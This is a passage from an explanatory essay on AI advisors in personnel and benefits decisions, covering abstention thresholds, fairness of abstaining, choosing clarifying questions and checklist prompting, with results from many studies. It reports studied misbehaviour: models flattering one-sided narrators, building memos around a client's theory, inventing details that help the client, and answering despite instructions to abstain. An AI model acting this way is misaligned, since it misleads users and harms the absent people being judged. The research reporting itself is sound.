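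The same records give a lower limit on how often the released answers will be right. Suppose the model was right in 700 of 1,000 past cases, and 560 of those 700 right answers fell below the cut-off. A right answer then has an 80% chance of release, and the limit is about 0.8 × 0.7 / 0.6, or 93%. The calculation treats the past success rate of 70% as the true rate, which is reasonable only with a large sample.

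The limit can work poorly if the uncertainty score does not separate right answers from wrong ones. Xu and colleagues improved the score using signals from inside the model, and across six datasets an average of 75% of the released answers were right. By Chow's rule, answers of that quality are worth giving only if λ is below 3.

Some earlier conformal methods limit the share of all cases in which a model answers and is wrong. A model that answered only 5% of cases and got every one of them wrong would meet a 5% limit. Xu and colleagues' method limits the share of the model's verdicts that are wrong, which is what a manager reading a verdict needs to know.

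All these guarantees assume that past and new cases are exchangeable, meaning roughly that they come from the same mix and could swap places without changing the probabilities. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, showed that a change in the mix can break the guarantees. They set thresholds to keep selective risk below 10% on multiple-choice science questions, then raised the share of hard questions from a third to a half. One model exceeded the limit in 47% of trials.

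Changing the prompt can also make an old threshold for answering unreliable. When the researchers asked the model to reason step by step but kept the old threshold, 20.3% of its answers were wrong. Setting a new threshold reduced this to 6.7%, but the model then answered only 36% of the questions, down from 67%. An employer that edits the advisor's instructions would have to repeat the calibration with enough labelled cases. Salem and colleagues could not certify any threshold with 25 labelled examples.

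Past cases with known answers are even harder to find for decisions about people. An employer that dismissed a clerk without asking whether she was on leave probably never found out, and its records will list the dismissal as correct. HMRC likewise counted people who did not reply as ineligible. A threshold calibrated on such records could guarantee agreement with past decisions, including the mistaken ones.

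### What happens to the person meanwhile

Chow's rule gives an abstention a score of zero, as if it had no consequences. A character-recognition machine that rejects a smudged character can pass it to someone who looks at the page. An advisor's abstention helps only if whoever decides next knows more or judges better than the advisor, or if waiting does less harm than giving a verdict.

In the earlier example, dismissing the clerk without further checks had an expected loss of 20. If the advisor abstains and the manager dismisses her anyway, the expected loss is still 20. If the abstention instead sends the case to a personnel officer who can recover the supervisor's messages, the expected loss might fall to 10, including the loss from the delay.

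Delaying a verdict usually harms someone. A clerk suspended without pay may miss her rent while the evidence remains inconclusive. A driver may lose her cover if nobody renews it while her insurer decides whether she concealed an accident. HMRC claimants with unresolved cases received no money in 2025. In 2026, claimants with equally incomplete evidence received at least another month's payments because the default had changed.

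An abstention should therefore say what happens until someone decides. In the clerk's case, the advisor could write:

> "I can't recommend for or against dismissal based on this file. She should stay on full pay, with no finding of misconduct recorded, until the personnel officer has reviewed the file. The officer should decide by Friday."

The default should normally leave the person's job, benefit or cover in place, unless a specific danger would justify an interim measure. An applicant for a new loan has no payments to continue, so the lender might instead hold the offered interest rate open. These defaults burden the requester, which gives it a reason to resolve the case.

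### When abstention helps some groups more than others

A confidence threshold can also reduce the average error while leaving one group worse off. Suppose a model judges 100 members of a group and gets 60 right with moderate confidence. It gets the other 40 wrong with high confidence, because it relies on a misleading cue. A threshold set between those two confidence levels would withhold the 60 right verdicts and keep the 40 wrong ones.

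*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found that, across five image and text datasets, abstaining on uncertain cases raised average accuracy but could widen the accuracy gaps between groups. For some groups, more abstention lowered accuracy. The paper proposed training a model to be about equally accurate for every group before letting it abstain. Abstention helped every group in models trained this way.

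Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, trained a small language model to recognise abusive comments. With ordinary training, keeping only the most confident 70% of predictions cut the overall error rate from 5.35% to 0.75%. But the error rate for comments mentioning white people, which had been 20 percentage points higher than for comments mentioning no group, was still 11 points higher. For comments mentioning Muslims, the gap fell from 9 points to about 4. The model had learned to treat mentions of some groups as signs of abuse, and it was often confident when that made it wrong. Each of these groups had fewer than 300 test comments, so these gaps are approximate.

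Surana also tried Group DRO, a training method that gives extra weight to whichever group the model handles worst. It is similar to the 2020 remedy, but here the overall error rate rose as the model answered fewer cases. The earlier result depended on groups having similar accuracy to begin with, and Group DRO left the 20-point gap in Surana's experiment almost unchanged, so the new result doesn't refute it. A developer who uses such training should check that it has equalised accuracy before relying on a threshold.

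Another remedy is a separate threshold for each group. Salem and colleagues grouped questions by difficulty. When they combined group thresholds with a stricter statistical test, two of their three models stayed within the error limit in every trial, but coverage fell from 85% to 48% for one and from 70% to 48% for the other. Setting thresholds by race or religion could be unlawful discrimination in many places, and small groups may not have enough past cases to set a threshold.

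Equal treatment can also mean giving verdicts at the same rate for each group. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) proves that a single confidence threshold keeps these rates equal at every setting only if the confidence score is statistically independent of group membership. Even then, the verdicts may be less accurate for one group than for another.

Confidence thresholds also tend to withhold verdicts most often from small groups. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) proposes abstaining only when the data rule out both possible verdicts for a subgroup, for example because people with identical records had clearly mixed outcomes. This avoids withholding decisions from people merely because their group is small. But a few past cases rarely rule out either verdict, so the method would issue more verdicts based on little evidence. That may be acceptable for approving loans,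 but so little evidence is a poor basis for dismissing someone.

Whichever remedy developers choose, they should compare groups on error and coverage together, and on how long people wait after the advisor abstains. An advisor that made equally few mistakes about part-time and full-time staff could still leave the part-timers suspended for twice as long.

### Choosing a response

The advisor should check the file against the list of material facts, then choose the first row below that fits. In a provisional verdict, the advisor makes a recommendation and names the unproven assumption it depends on.

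| Situation | Response | What the advisor should add |
|---|---|---|
| Every material fact is present and confidence exceeds the threshold for that action | Verdict | The evidence for each condition of the rule |
| A fact is missing and the requester probably knows it | Question | How the answer could change the recommendation |
| Records or another person could supply the fact, and it is worth the delay or the procedure requires it | Inquiry | Whom to ask, a deadline and any interim measure |
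| The advisor cannot resolve the case, but someone with more knowledge or authority can, and the person can wait safely | Abstention | Who decides, by when, and what happens until then |
| Someone must decide now, or nobody will ever have the missing fact | Provisional verdict | The assumption, what would reverse the verdict and how to reopen the case |

If the advisor can't tell whether the file is complete, it should treat any listed item it cannot find as missing. It should not keep withholding a verdict just because something unlisted might exist, since that is true of every file.

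A provisional verdict carries the most risk, because a busy manager can act on the recommendation and ignore the assumption. The advisor should state the assumption in the same sentence as the verdict and recommend an action that does limited harm if the assumption is wrong. For example, it could recommend moving the clerk to a shift with more cover instead of dismissing her.

Suppose the supervisor has died, nobody can recover his messages, and the clerk insists that he approved her leave. Abstaining again would only prolong her suspension. The earlier estimate of a 0.8 chance of misconduct left out her account, and the blank leave record fits her account as well as it fits the manager's. The advisor could assume that no record of a refusal exists, recommend that she return to work with no finding against her, and advise the company to reopen the case if such a record turns up.

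## Asking the right question of the right person

An advisor that decides to ask about the clerk's leave still has to choose what to ask, how to word it and whom to ask. The answer to a good question could change the recommendation. The wording does not presume guilt, and the question goes to someone who can know the answer.

| Question | Person asked | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| "Where did she go on those three days?" | Manager | Poor: the manager probably doesn't know, and the answer would not show whether she had leave |
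| "Why did you skip three shifts without telling anyone?" | Clerk | Leading: she cannot answer without accepting that she told nobody |
| "You never approved any leave for her, did you?" | Supervisor | Leading: "no" is the easy answer, particularly if he forgot to record the leave |
| "Did she talk to you about taking 3, 4 or 5 March off? What did you each say?" | Supervisor | Good: he would know, and either answer matters |
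| "The log shows you absent on 3, 4 and 5 March. What happened?" | Clerk | Good: she can say that she had leave, was ill or was in fact at work |

The last question is open, so her reply may be vague. If she says only "I had the days off", the advisor should ask a more specific question, such as who agreed to the time off and how.

### Choosing the missing fact

*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) tests whether models can pick the question that makes a problem solvable. Each problem in logic, planning or grade-school maths is missing one necessary fact, and the model chooses a question from a list. The logic problems give a few traits of an imaginary person called Alice and some rules about her, such as that she is stubborn if she is both jittery and strange. The model has to work out which unknown trait would settle whether she is, say, pleasant.

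GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other leading models of the time chose the right question for more than 80% of the maths problems but only 40–50% of the logic and planning problems. They had trouble even with problems they could solve when given all the information. Similarly, an advisor could know the absence policy well enough to judge a complete file and still ask the manager a useless question.

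MediQ, a 2024 medical benchmark, had models question a simulated patient before answering. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model judged by its final answers on such tests can score well without asking anything useful. A model with 30 billion parameters could answer roughly 60–70% of MediQ's cases correctly from the opening information alone.

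The researchers' own test suite, MT-InfoSeek, has 5,251 problems in maths, logic, biology, medicine and general knowledge. Each set of opening clues comes with several possible answers, and the researchers test the model on all of them, so guessing the most likely one does not work. The model asks one question at a time and decides when to stop. The researchers separately record whether it has collected enough facts to determine the answer and whether it answers correctly.

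The models tested included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and several open models. In the logic problems, the models almost always recognised that something was missing, although a multiple-choice question about how many facts were missing may have prompted them. They tended to underestimate the number. With two facts missing, they guessed too low about four times as often as too high. No model picked exactly the right facts in more than 40% of these problems, or in more than 20% when three were missing. Telling the models how many facts to look for helped only modestly.

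The models also often stopped asking questions too early. An advisor might ask whether the supervisor agreed to the clerk's leave, hear that he said "fine" in a corridor, and give a verdict without asking whether the supervisor had the authority to approve it.

A poor first question did less damage. Models that followed one with a relevant question collected enough facts almost as often as those that started well. Spreading the same number of questions over several turns often worked better than asking them all at once, because the model could use each answer to choose the next question. That suits a manager who is already at the keyboard, but if the clerk takes two days to answer each message, one message with three short questions is probably better than three messages. Huang and colleagues treated every question as equally burdensome, but acknowledge that real questions differ in effort,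 delay, invasiveness and risk.

The order of the questions mattered too. Some of the medical problems followed diagnostic guidelines. For example, a doctor needs to know whether pelvic pain is acute or chronic before choosing the next examination. Models that collected every necessary fact but in the wrong order were less accurate than those that followed the guideline. In the clerk's case, the advisor should confirm that she was due at work before asking whether anyone excused her.

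### Noticing a gap without asking about it

A model may recognise that a request is unclear and still answer it. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 1,000 factual questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. An ambiguous question might ask who played Annie without naming the film. When asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most models identified 60–80% of the ambiguous ones. When simply asked to answer the same questions, even the models that sought clarification most often did so only about 5% of the time.

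Most models also labeled many clear questions ambiguous, so some of that apparent awareness was probably a general tendency to use the label. Supplying relevant Wikipedia passages made the models even less likely to ask for clarification.

*Silent Arbitration* (2026) found a similar gap when models received conflicting instructions. They often acknowledged the conflict when asked directly, but rarely mentioned it in ordinary answers. In 45% of cases they followed one instruction and dropped the other.

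In MT-InfoSeek, models whose written reasoning mentioned the particular missing facts were more likely to recover from a poor first question, but those that noted only that information was missing were not. This suggests that it is more useful for an advisor to notice that nobody has asked the supervisor than to notice that the file may be incomplete.

Legal advice is closer to decisions about people. In *LexPilot* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), 16 students read summaries of real Chinese civil cases for two minutes each, then wrote requests for advice from memory, taking the plaintiff's side. Students without legal training wrote requests nearly as long as the law students' but included 68% of the facts that decided the cases, compared with 87% for the law students.

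The researchers gave the incomplete requests to GPT-5.4, GLM-5 and Kimi-K2.5. Depending on the model, only 4.2–7.3% of replies stated that the facts were insufficient, while 34.4–41.3% predicted the verdict. Another 27.4–34.7% gave general advice that explained how the outcome would depend on the missing facts, so the 4.2–7.3% range understates how often the models took the gap into account. Conditional answers can help a careful manager, but a less careful manager can pick whichever condition supports the decision he already wanted.

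### What newer models do when told to ask

LexPilot's main experiment prompted ten newer models to ask a question when an essential detail was missing and otherwise to predict the verdict. It covered 432 real cases, each with a complete and an incomplete version. A second model played the client. The verdict scores below measure agreement with the court, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level.

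| | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete cases treated as complete | 16% | 19% | 20% |
| Complete cases treated as incomplete | 39% | 39% | 38% |
| Verdict score without questions | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Verdict score after questions that found the missing facts | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Verdict score after questions that missed them | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
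| Verdict score on complete cases | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.59 |

With this prompt, the models caught most of the incomplete cases but wanted more information in nearly two-fifths of the complete ones.

Irrelevant questions led to worse verdicts than no questions. This may be because an irrelevant exchange makes a thin file look thorough, though the experiment did not test this. The researchers also wrote these dialogues into the file in advance, so the effect may differ in a live conversation. In a separate test, they required each model to ask a question and gave it two attempts. Claude Opus 5, which did best, still failed to ask any relevant, answerable question in 26% of cases. The three leading models found it hardest to ask about disputed amounts, which matter a great deal to lenders and benefit agencies.

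The simulated client gave a correct and sufficient answer to 94% of direct questions and 92% of questions that used everyday language or mentioned a piece of evidence. Broad questions that named a legal topic without requesting a particular fact rarely drew out new information. This result may not apply to people, because the researchers had instructed the simulated client to withhold unrelated details. A clerk who is asked "What happened?" has good reason to volunteer that she had leave.

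### Collecting an account without checking it

*DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) measured whether models follow up on what a client tells them. For each of 461 Chinese and US court cases, two versions of the facts were written, one with what the client believed and one with what the court record supported. The two versions conflicted on about 69% of the facts. Each of 26 models interviewed a simulated client for up to ten turns and then wrote a legal memo. The client knew only the first version.

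GPT-5.5, the best performer overall, covered 84% of the facts but asked only 58% of the follow-up and verification questions that legal experts considered necessary. GLM-5.1 covered 77% of the facts and asked 36% of the questions. An advisor with this weakness would record that the clerk "had no leave" without asking how the manager knew.

In one pay dispute, Claude Opus 4.6 covered 95% of the facts but handled only 10% of them correctly in its memo. The client believed his employer had underpaid his wages, and the model built its analysis around that theory without first checking whether any contract or policy entitled him to a bonus. In another case, the client gave short, evasive answers, and Kimi-K2.6 filled the gaps with details that strengthened the client's claim.

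Zhang, Shi and colleagues call this pattern legal sycophancy. One sign is a question that only seeks confirmation, such as "So she gave no notice at all?" They recommend that future tests score whether each question is leading. DLawBench does not, so its results don't show how often models ask leading questions.

The models also did worse with clients who deferred to them or were reluctant to talk than with clients who challenged them. A clerk who is afraid of losing her job may well answer in half-sentences. The advisor should treat what she leaves out as unknown and recommend a gentler follow-up, perhaps with a colleague or union representative present.

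### When only one side tells the story

Asking the manager more questions produces more of the manager's account, and models tend to accept the account they receive. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose 1,591 conflicts in which the forum had cleared the poster, and used GPT-4o to rewrite each story from the other person's point of view. Eleven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, judged both versions. On average, they cleared both narrators in 48% of the conflicts.

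In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) repeated the test on newer models with 1,000 pairs of stories. They compared the programming interface, which companies use to build their own tools, with the consumer app that a manager might open privately.

| Model | Both narrators cleared, programming interface | Both narrators cleared, consumer app |
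|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11% | 21% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82% | 43% |

Three of the four did better through the programming interface than the average in the earlier study, but the rate roughly doubled for each of them in the app. A company that tests an advisor through one route therefore learns little about the other. Reasoning may also help. Wang's short course project, *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, found that DeepSeek R1, which reasons step by step, was less likely to side with both narrators. Klem and Peters had switched reasoning off for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

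If each story leaves out whatever makes its narrator look bad, a model may clear both narrators by judging each story fairly on its contents, without flattering anyone. The main tests also allowed only a one-word verdict, so the model could not ask for the other side. The narrators were asking about their own conduct, whereas the manager is asking about somebody else's.

*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) helps to separate these explanations. It compares how seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, assessed the same posts in an independent evaluation and in a reply to the user. The models tended more towards agreeing with the user or avoiding a position in their replies than in their evaluations. Missing information cannot explain this difference, because the posts were the same.

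The user's tone can matter too. *SyPS* (2026) warns that tests with neutral wording may understate the problem, because real users often show confidence, distress or a wish for approval. For example, a manager who complains that "I've been more than patient with her" is also giving the advisor a cue to agree.

An AI advisor that sides with the user also gives less attention to the absent person. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) compared a sycophantic model with a less sycophantic one in discussions of personal conflicts. The sycophantic model mentioned the other person less often and was much less likely to prompt the user to consider that person's point of view. Such a model would tend not to ask the user, "What does she say happened?"

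A model that has not heard from the absent person may rely on assumptions about people like them. *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* (2026) varied the gender of both people in 11,270 one-sided accounts. The four models tested favoured women, and their judgments of the narrator depended more on the other person's gender than on the narrator's own. An advisor could treat a male clerk and a female clerk differently even if their files were identical, and hearing from the clerk would give it better evidence.

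A developer can use a system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model, to tell it to be neutral, but *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that system prompts only partly reduce this kind of sycophancy. Even a perfectly neutral advisor would lack the clerk's account.

### Choosing whom to ask

The value of a question can depend greatly on who is asked. In the earlier example of the clerk, there was a 0.8 chance that she had no leave, and the losses were 100 for wrongly dismissing her and 30 for wrongly keeping her. The advisor asks someone whether anybody approved her leave. For simplicity, we assume that nobody would say "yes" if she had none. The value of the question then depends on how likely the person is to say "no" when she did have leave.

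| Person asked | Chance of "no" if she had leave | Chance of misconduct after a "no" | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager who has seen only the leave system | 0.7 | 85% | 6 |
| Supervisor who remembers and has nothing to hide | 0.1 | 98% | 18 |
| Supervisor who may want to hide his own mistake | 0.5 | 89% | 10 |

The manager's "no" adds little because he would probably give the same answer either way. A "yes" would be more convincing, since he would be admitting that he forgot to record the leave.

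If the clerk would say she had leave whether or not it was true, asking her a yes-or-no question about it has no value in this calculation. Asking who approved the leave, when and how is more useful, because her answer could lead to a message or a witness that would change the probabilities.

Records are the best place to start if someone would normally have recorded the fact at the time and the check is quick. A door log could show that the clerk was at work after all, and a revised rota could show that she was no longer due in. Records that the accuser did not create are more useful than the accuser's own notes. A missing entry is evidence against her only to the extent that the system reliably records such events, and this leave system may not.

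The advisor should recommend hearing from the affected person whenever the missing context concerns their reasons, knowledge or intentions, and whenever the law or the employer's procedure gives them a right to be heard. The advisor should receive their answer in their own words rather than in the manager's summary.

A third party is most useful when two accounts conflict and that person saw or heard what happened. The employer should choose someone with little to gain from either answer, speak to witnesses separately, and ask what they observed rather than what they think of the clerk. If the manager is also a witness, someone else should ask the questions.

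Sometimes the advisor can reach only the manager. It can still ask questions that the manager can answer first-hand, such as "Have you asked her what happened?" and "Which records did you check?" If the manager has not spoken to her, the advisor should recommend doing so before it goes any further.

### Handling false answers

Most tests of question-asking assume honest answers. LexPilot's main experiment used cooperative clients, and Huang and colleagues leave inconsistent and unreliable answers to future work. Real managers, clerks and witnesses misremember, guess and sometimes lie.

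Models may give too much weight to a source that merely sounds reliable. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that models revise their answers towards claims attributed to the user or to other sources, especially when the prompt presents the source as more reliable. The paper suggests that agreeing with a user's factual errors is probably part of a general tendency to absorb information from the prompt. An advisor might therefore give "HR confirmed she had no leave" more weight than the manager's own word, even if HR looked at the same blank screen as the manager, so it should ask what HR checked.

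The advisor should also ask for verifiable details. "He approved it by text on Monday evening" gives the employer something to look for, unlike "he knew about it." The same standard should apply to both sides, so if the clerk has to produce the message, the manager should have to show how he knows she gave no notice.

A false answer does not prove the original allegation. The clerk might say she had flu to hide from her manager that she was in court over a custody dispute. That lie makes her less credible, but the supervisor may still have approved the days off. The advisor should recommend checking the approval another way.

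### Asking for less private information

An inquiry can harm the clerk even if it clears her. If the manager asks her whole team whether she skipped work, her colleagues will remember the suspicion long after the company drops it. Asking the supervisor privately about three dates would reveal much less about the suspicion and be more likely to get the answer.

The advisor should request the least intrusive fact that would settle the point. If the issue is whether an employee's leave was approved, the advisor doesn't need to know what she used it for. If the issue is illness, a personnel officer or occupational health service could confirm that the policy covers the absence without telling the manager her diagnosis. The manager should not paste a full medical note into the advisor when one sentence would do.

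Some private facts still matter to the decision. The clerk may want to explain that pregnancy made her ill, and an advisor that avoided the subject to protect her privacy could recommend an unlawful warning. The advisor can suggest letting her know that she may give any relevant reason in confidence, and whom to tell, so that she chooses what to disclose.

### When questions become a search for grounds to punish

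Suppose the manager learns that the supervisor probably approved the leave, then asks the advisor what else to look for. The advisor could propose searching the clerk's emails, till records and past timesheets. If it checks 20 things, and each has an independent 5% chance of looking suspicious for an innocent employee, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. HMRC had a similar problem when it extended its search for absences from one year to five, which gave ordinary holidays more chances to look like emigration.

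Before recommending a question, the advisor should be able to state what each answer would mean. If one answer would make misconduct more likely, another must make it less likely. "Did she seem nervous when you spoke to her?" fails this test if the manager would treat nerves as a sign of guilt and calm as a sign that she didn't care. "Did she text a shift lead?" passes because a message would help her, and a complete phone record without one would count against her.

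The advisor can still ask questions that might hurt her case. It can fairly ask whether she has had an earlier warning if the policy makes the penalty depend on it, as Luna's attendance rule did. The question stops being fair when the manager has already decided to dismiss her and wants any past fault that would justify it.

An inquiry into the leave may turn up something serious by accident, such as messages about stolen stock. The employer does not have to ignore them, but it should treat the theft as a separate allegation, with its own evidence and a chance for the clerk to reply. It should still record that she had permission to be away.

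## Making a deployed model check the file

Most organisations that want an AI advisor buy access to a finished model and cannot retrain it. They can still change its instructions, restrict the form of its answers, split the work into several steps, or let ordinary software decide when the file is complete. Any of these can make the advisor ask about the clerk's leave more often, but some also make it ask when the supervisor's note is already in the file.

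### The Colorado unemployment test

The most direct comparison of these methods concerns unemployment insurance, where an adjudicator decides whether someone who has lost or left a job can receive benefits. *Learning When Not to Decide* (Afane, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI systems on 250 questions about Colorado's rules. The state's labor department gave the researchers the internal guides it uses to train adjudicators.

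For 111 of the questions, the file held everything needed for an answer. The researchers removed one to four critical facts from the files for the other 139, so the correct response to those was "inconclusive". In one case, a worker was dismissed for using a controlled substance at work without a prescription. The law sets five requirements for such a case, and the incomplete version did not cover one of them.

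The systems were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3, GPT 5.2 and NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers questions about uploaded documents. All four received the same statutes, regulations and official guidance, so they had the state's description of what an adjudicator needs to know.

With a plain prompt, the systems answered 84–90% of the complete questions correctly but recognised only 8–30% of the incomplete ones. Their overall scores ranged from 42% to 54%. Answering "inconclusive" every time would have scored 56%, but it would not have helped anyone reach a decision.

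Files that lacked a single fact were especially hard. Sonnet 4.5 and NotebookLM each recognised only 7% of them as incomplete. GPT 5.2 did much better when the gaps were large, recognising 70% of the files that lacked four facts. That helps little in the clerk's case, where the manager attaches plenty of documents and only the leave is in doubt.

Sonnet 4.5 also tended to guess against the claimant. It denied benefits in 94 of the 139 incomplete cases (68%), although none of those files contained a disqualifying fact. It may have treated a requirement as failed when the file had no information about it.

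The plain prompt probably contributed to these results, because it included the instruction to "provide clear determination and reasoning in one paragraph" and did not mention that the systems could answer "inconclusive". A manager who types "Should I dismiss her?" applies similar pressure. The results are therefore a reasonable guide to casual use, but they don't show what the same systems can do with better instructions.

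### What added instructions changed

Afane and colleagues then gave three of the systems a longer prompt, with instructions to check each legal requirement, deadline and threshold, to assume nothing that the file left out, and, if critical facts were missing, to answer "inconclusive" and name them. The researchers also told the systems to assume, unless the file indicated otherwise, that the claimant was available for work and had earned enough to qualify. Those two requirements apply to nearly every claim, and checking them had caused the most common problems.

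| System | Complete files, plain prompt | Complete files, added instructions | Incomplete files, plain prompt | Incomplete files, added instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 90% | 8% | 44% |
| Gemini 3 | 90% | 88% | 15% | 65% |
| GPT 5.2 | 85% | 68% | 30% | 90% |

GPT 5.2 changed the most. It recognised about 83 more incomplete files but gave the right answer on about 19 fewer complete ones, probably because it deferred on files it should have decided. Whether that is an improvement depends on how many files are incomplete in practice. At the same rates, if 100 of 1,000 files were incomplete, the model with the instructions would recognise 60 more incomplete files but give about 150 fewer correct verdicts on complete ones.

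Not every model showed the trade-off. Sonnet 4.5 improved on both kinds of file, but it still gave a verdict on more than half of the incomplete ones, even though the prompt told it not to.

Asking for more reasoning undid much of the benefit of the added instructions. When GPT 5.2 also had to reason step by step, it recognised 57% of the incomplete files instead of 90%, while its score on complete files rose from 68% to 87%. When several copies of the model debated the case, they recognised 49% of the incomplete files and scored 76% on the complete ones. A further instruction to look for gaps made these methods better at recognising incomplete files but worse on complete ones. With that instruction, a method that explores several lines of reasoning recognised 96% of the incomplete files but got only 53% of the complete ones right.

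An instruction to defer sometimes has very little effect. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) tells code-writing models to answer only if they are more than 95% confident and otherwise to write "I don't know". The models still tended to write a program. One wrote code to test whether a number was the sum of two squares, when the task asked about the difference of two squares.

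A model may also detect the gap and answer anyway, as in the earlier tests with ambiguous questions. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) reports that reasoning models abstained on only 18.6–41.4% of questions that lacked necessary information. One remedy is to make the check a separate step and allow a verdict only if the file passes.

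### The checklist method, step by step

Afane and colleagues built such a system and called it SPEC, for Structured Prompting for Evidence Checklists. It runs on an unmodified model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the main test, and calls it several times with different instructions:

1. **Retrieve the rules.** The system finds the relevant law and guidance and copies them as whole passages, so that a requirement with several parts stays together.
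2. **Plan.** The model reads the question and writes instructions for the later steps to suit the type of case.
3. **List the requirements.** A separate call turns the passages into a checklist of legal requirements, other considerations and principles from past cases. It may not assess the facts.
4. **Match each item to a fact.** Another call marks each item as satisfied, quoting the words in the file that satisfy it, or as unaddressed. It then judges whether each unaddressed item is critical or irrelevant to this case.
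5. **Review.** A further call checks that work independently. It can reject a fact as legally too weak, or dismiss a gap because the answer follows from other facts or could not change the outcome.
6. **Decide or defer.** If no critical gap remains, the system gives a verdict. Otherwise it answers "inconclusive" and lists what is missing.

In one of the researchers' examples, an employer permanently cuts a worker's pay from $35 to $25 an hour, citing its budget. The worker quits within a week. The usual rate for the job in that area is $32 to $38. Under Colorado's guidance, the adjudicator must consider whether the cut was unreasonable and whether the worker objected. Whether it was unreasonable depends partly on whether the employer cut everyone's pay or only this worker's, and on whether the others accepted the cut.

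The matching step could return quotes for the pay rates but nothing about the co-workers or any objection. The reviewer would then have to decide whether either gap could change the result. If so, the adjudicator would receive a specific question to ask, such as whether the rest of the team took the same cut, rather than just a warning that the file was thin.

Several rules stop the model from filling gaps itself. To judge how serious misconduct was, the model must know how often it happened, how far it went and whether the worker intended it. A comparison needs actual numbers. If the worker and the employer disagree on a decisive point, the model must treat the disagreement as a critical gap and must not take silence as evidence for either side.

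To prevent needless deferrals, SPEC also accepts any stated fact that nothing else in the file contradicts, without requiring proof. This works for test questions, whose stated facts are true by design. But with the clerk's file, it would accept the manager's phrase "without notice" and tick the item off. An employer that adapts the method should record who supplied each fact and treat the manager's description as an allegation until the clerk has answered it.

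### Which parts of SPEC mattered

SPEC was right on 89% of the complete files and 89% of the incomplete ones. The researchers then removed or merged parts of it to see which ones mattered:

| Version | Complete files | Incomplete files |
|---|---|---|
| Full SPEC | 89% | 89% |
| Fixed prompts instead of tailored ones | 86% | 83% |
| Listing, matching and review in one call | 83% | 75% |
| Listing and matching merged, separate review | 85% | 73% |
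| Separate listing, matching and review merged | 85% | 70% |

The version that did everything in one call recognised 75% of the incomplete files, compared with 44% when Sonnet 4.5 had only the added instructions. Much of the improvement seems to come from making the model write out the requirements and compare them with the facts. Separating all three steps added another 14 percentage points. The results of the last three versions differ by only a few files, so their order means little, though the researchers consider the independent reviewer the most important part.

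The extra calls take more money and time than a single answer, and Afane and colleagues leave that trade-off for later work. For a dismissal or a stopped benefit, the harm of a mistake far outweighs the expense of a few more model calls. An agency with millions of claims might start with the fixed prompts, which lose some accuracy but which its lawyers can also read before anyone uses them.

The balance between the two kinds of error depended on the underlying model. SPEC gave verdicts more readily and missed more gaps with Gemini 3, while with GPT 5.2 it deferred more, including on complete files. An organisation that upgrades the model behind its advisor could therefore change how often the advisor asks questions, even if the prompts stay the same.

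### How far the Colorado results carry

SPEC got credit for answering "inconclusive" whether or not it identified the right missing fact, so the 89% does not measure how often an adjudicator would have received a useful question. This is a substantial gap in the evidence, because earlier tests found that models often recognise that something is missing but then ask about the wrong thing.

The incomplete files were also tidier than real ones, because the researchers made them by deleting facts from complete cases. Real files contain vague statements, disputed accounts and facts whose legal relevance is unclear. All the questions came from one state, and nobody tested what happens when an adjudicator replies to SPEC's request and continues the case.

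Afane and colleagues expect SPEC's advantage to be larger in practice, because human adjudicators in a related Colorado trial sought more facts in 87% of claims. The advantage would be larger over systems that rarely defer, but not over every system. If 87% of the test files had been incomplete, GPT 5.2 with added instructions would have scored about 87% overall, two points behind SPEC instead of nine. Always answering "inconclusive" would also have scored 87%. An agency with that mix of files should look mainly at the few complete ones, where GPT 5.2 got 68% right and SPEC 89%.

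The 87% figure may not describe Colorado's ordinary caseload either. It comes from *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, in which Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) gave eight adjudicators a sample of 200 past claims, all from people who had quit their jobs. The researchers had balanced the sample by several characteristics, including whether the original adjudicator had asked for more information.

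Their trial is more useful as a test of whether AI help with writing questions improves fact-finding. Each week, the adjudicators worked either alone or with a small Llama model that suggested topics and drafted questions for the claimant and employer. All eight called the tool useful. It saved an average of four seconds per questionnaire, which could easily be chance, and the average number of questions rose from 3.8 to 4.3. Reviewers who did not know which drafts were written with the tool saw no clear difference in quality.

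Two adjudicators were the exception. They reported that the tool often suggested topics they would have missed. Reviewers strongly preferred the drafts they wrote with it, and using it closed a gap in quality between them and their colleagues. The result is tentative because it comes from only two people, but it suggests that a list of missing facts most helps someone who would not have thought of them. A manager who has never handled a disputed absence would probably gain more from one than a personnel officer who handles such cases every week.

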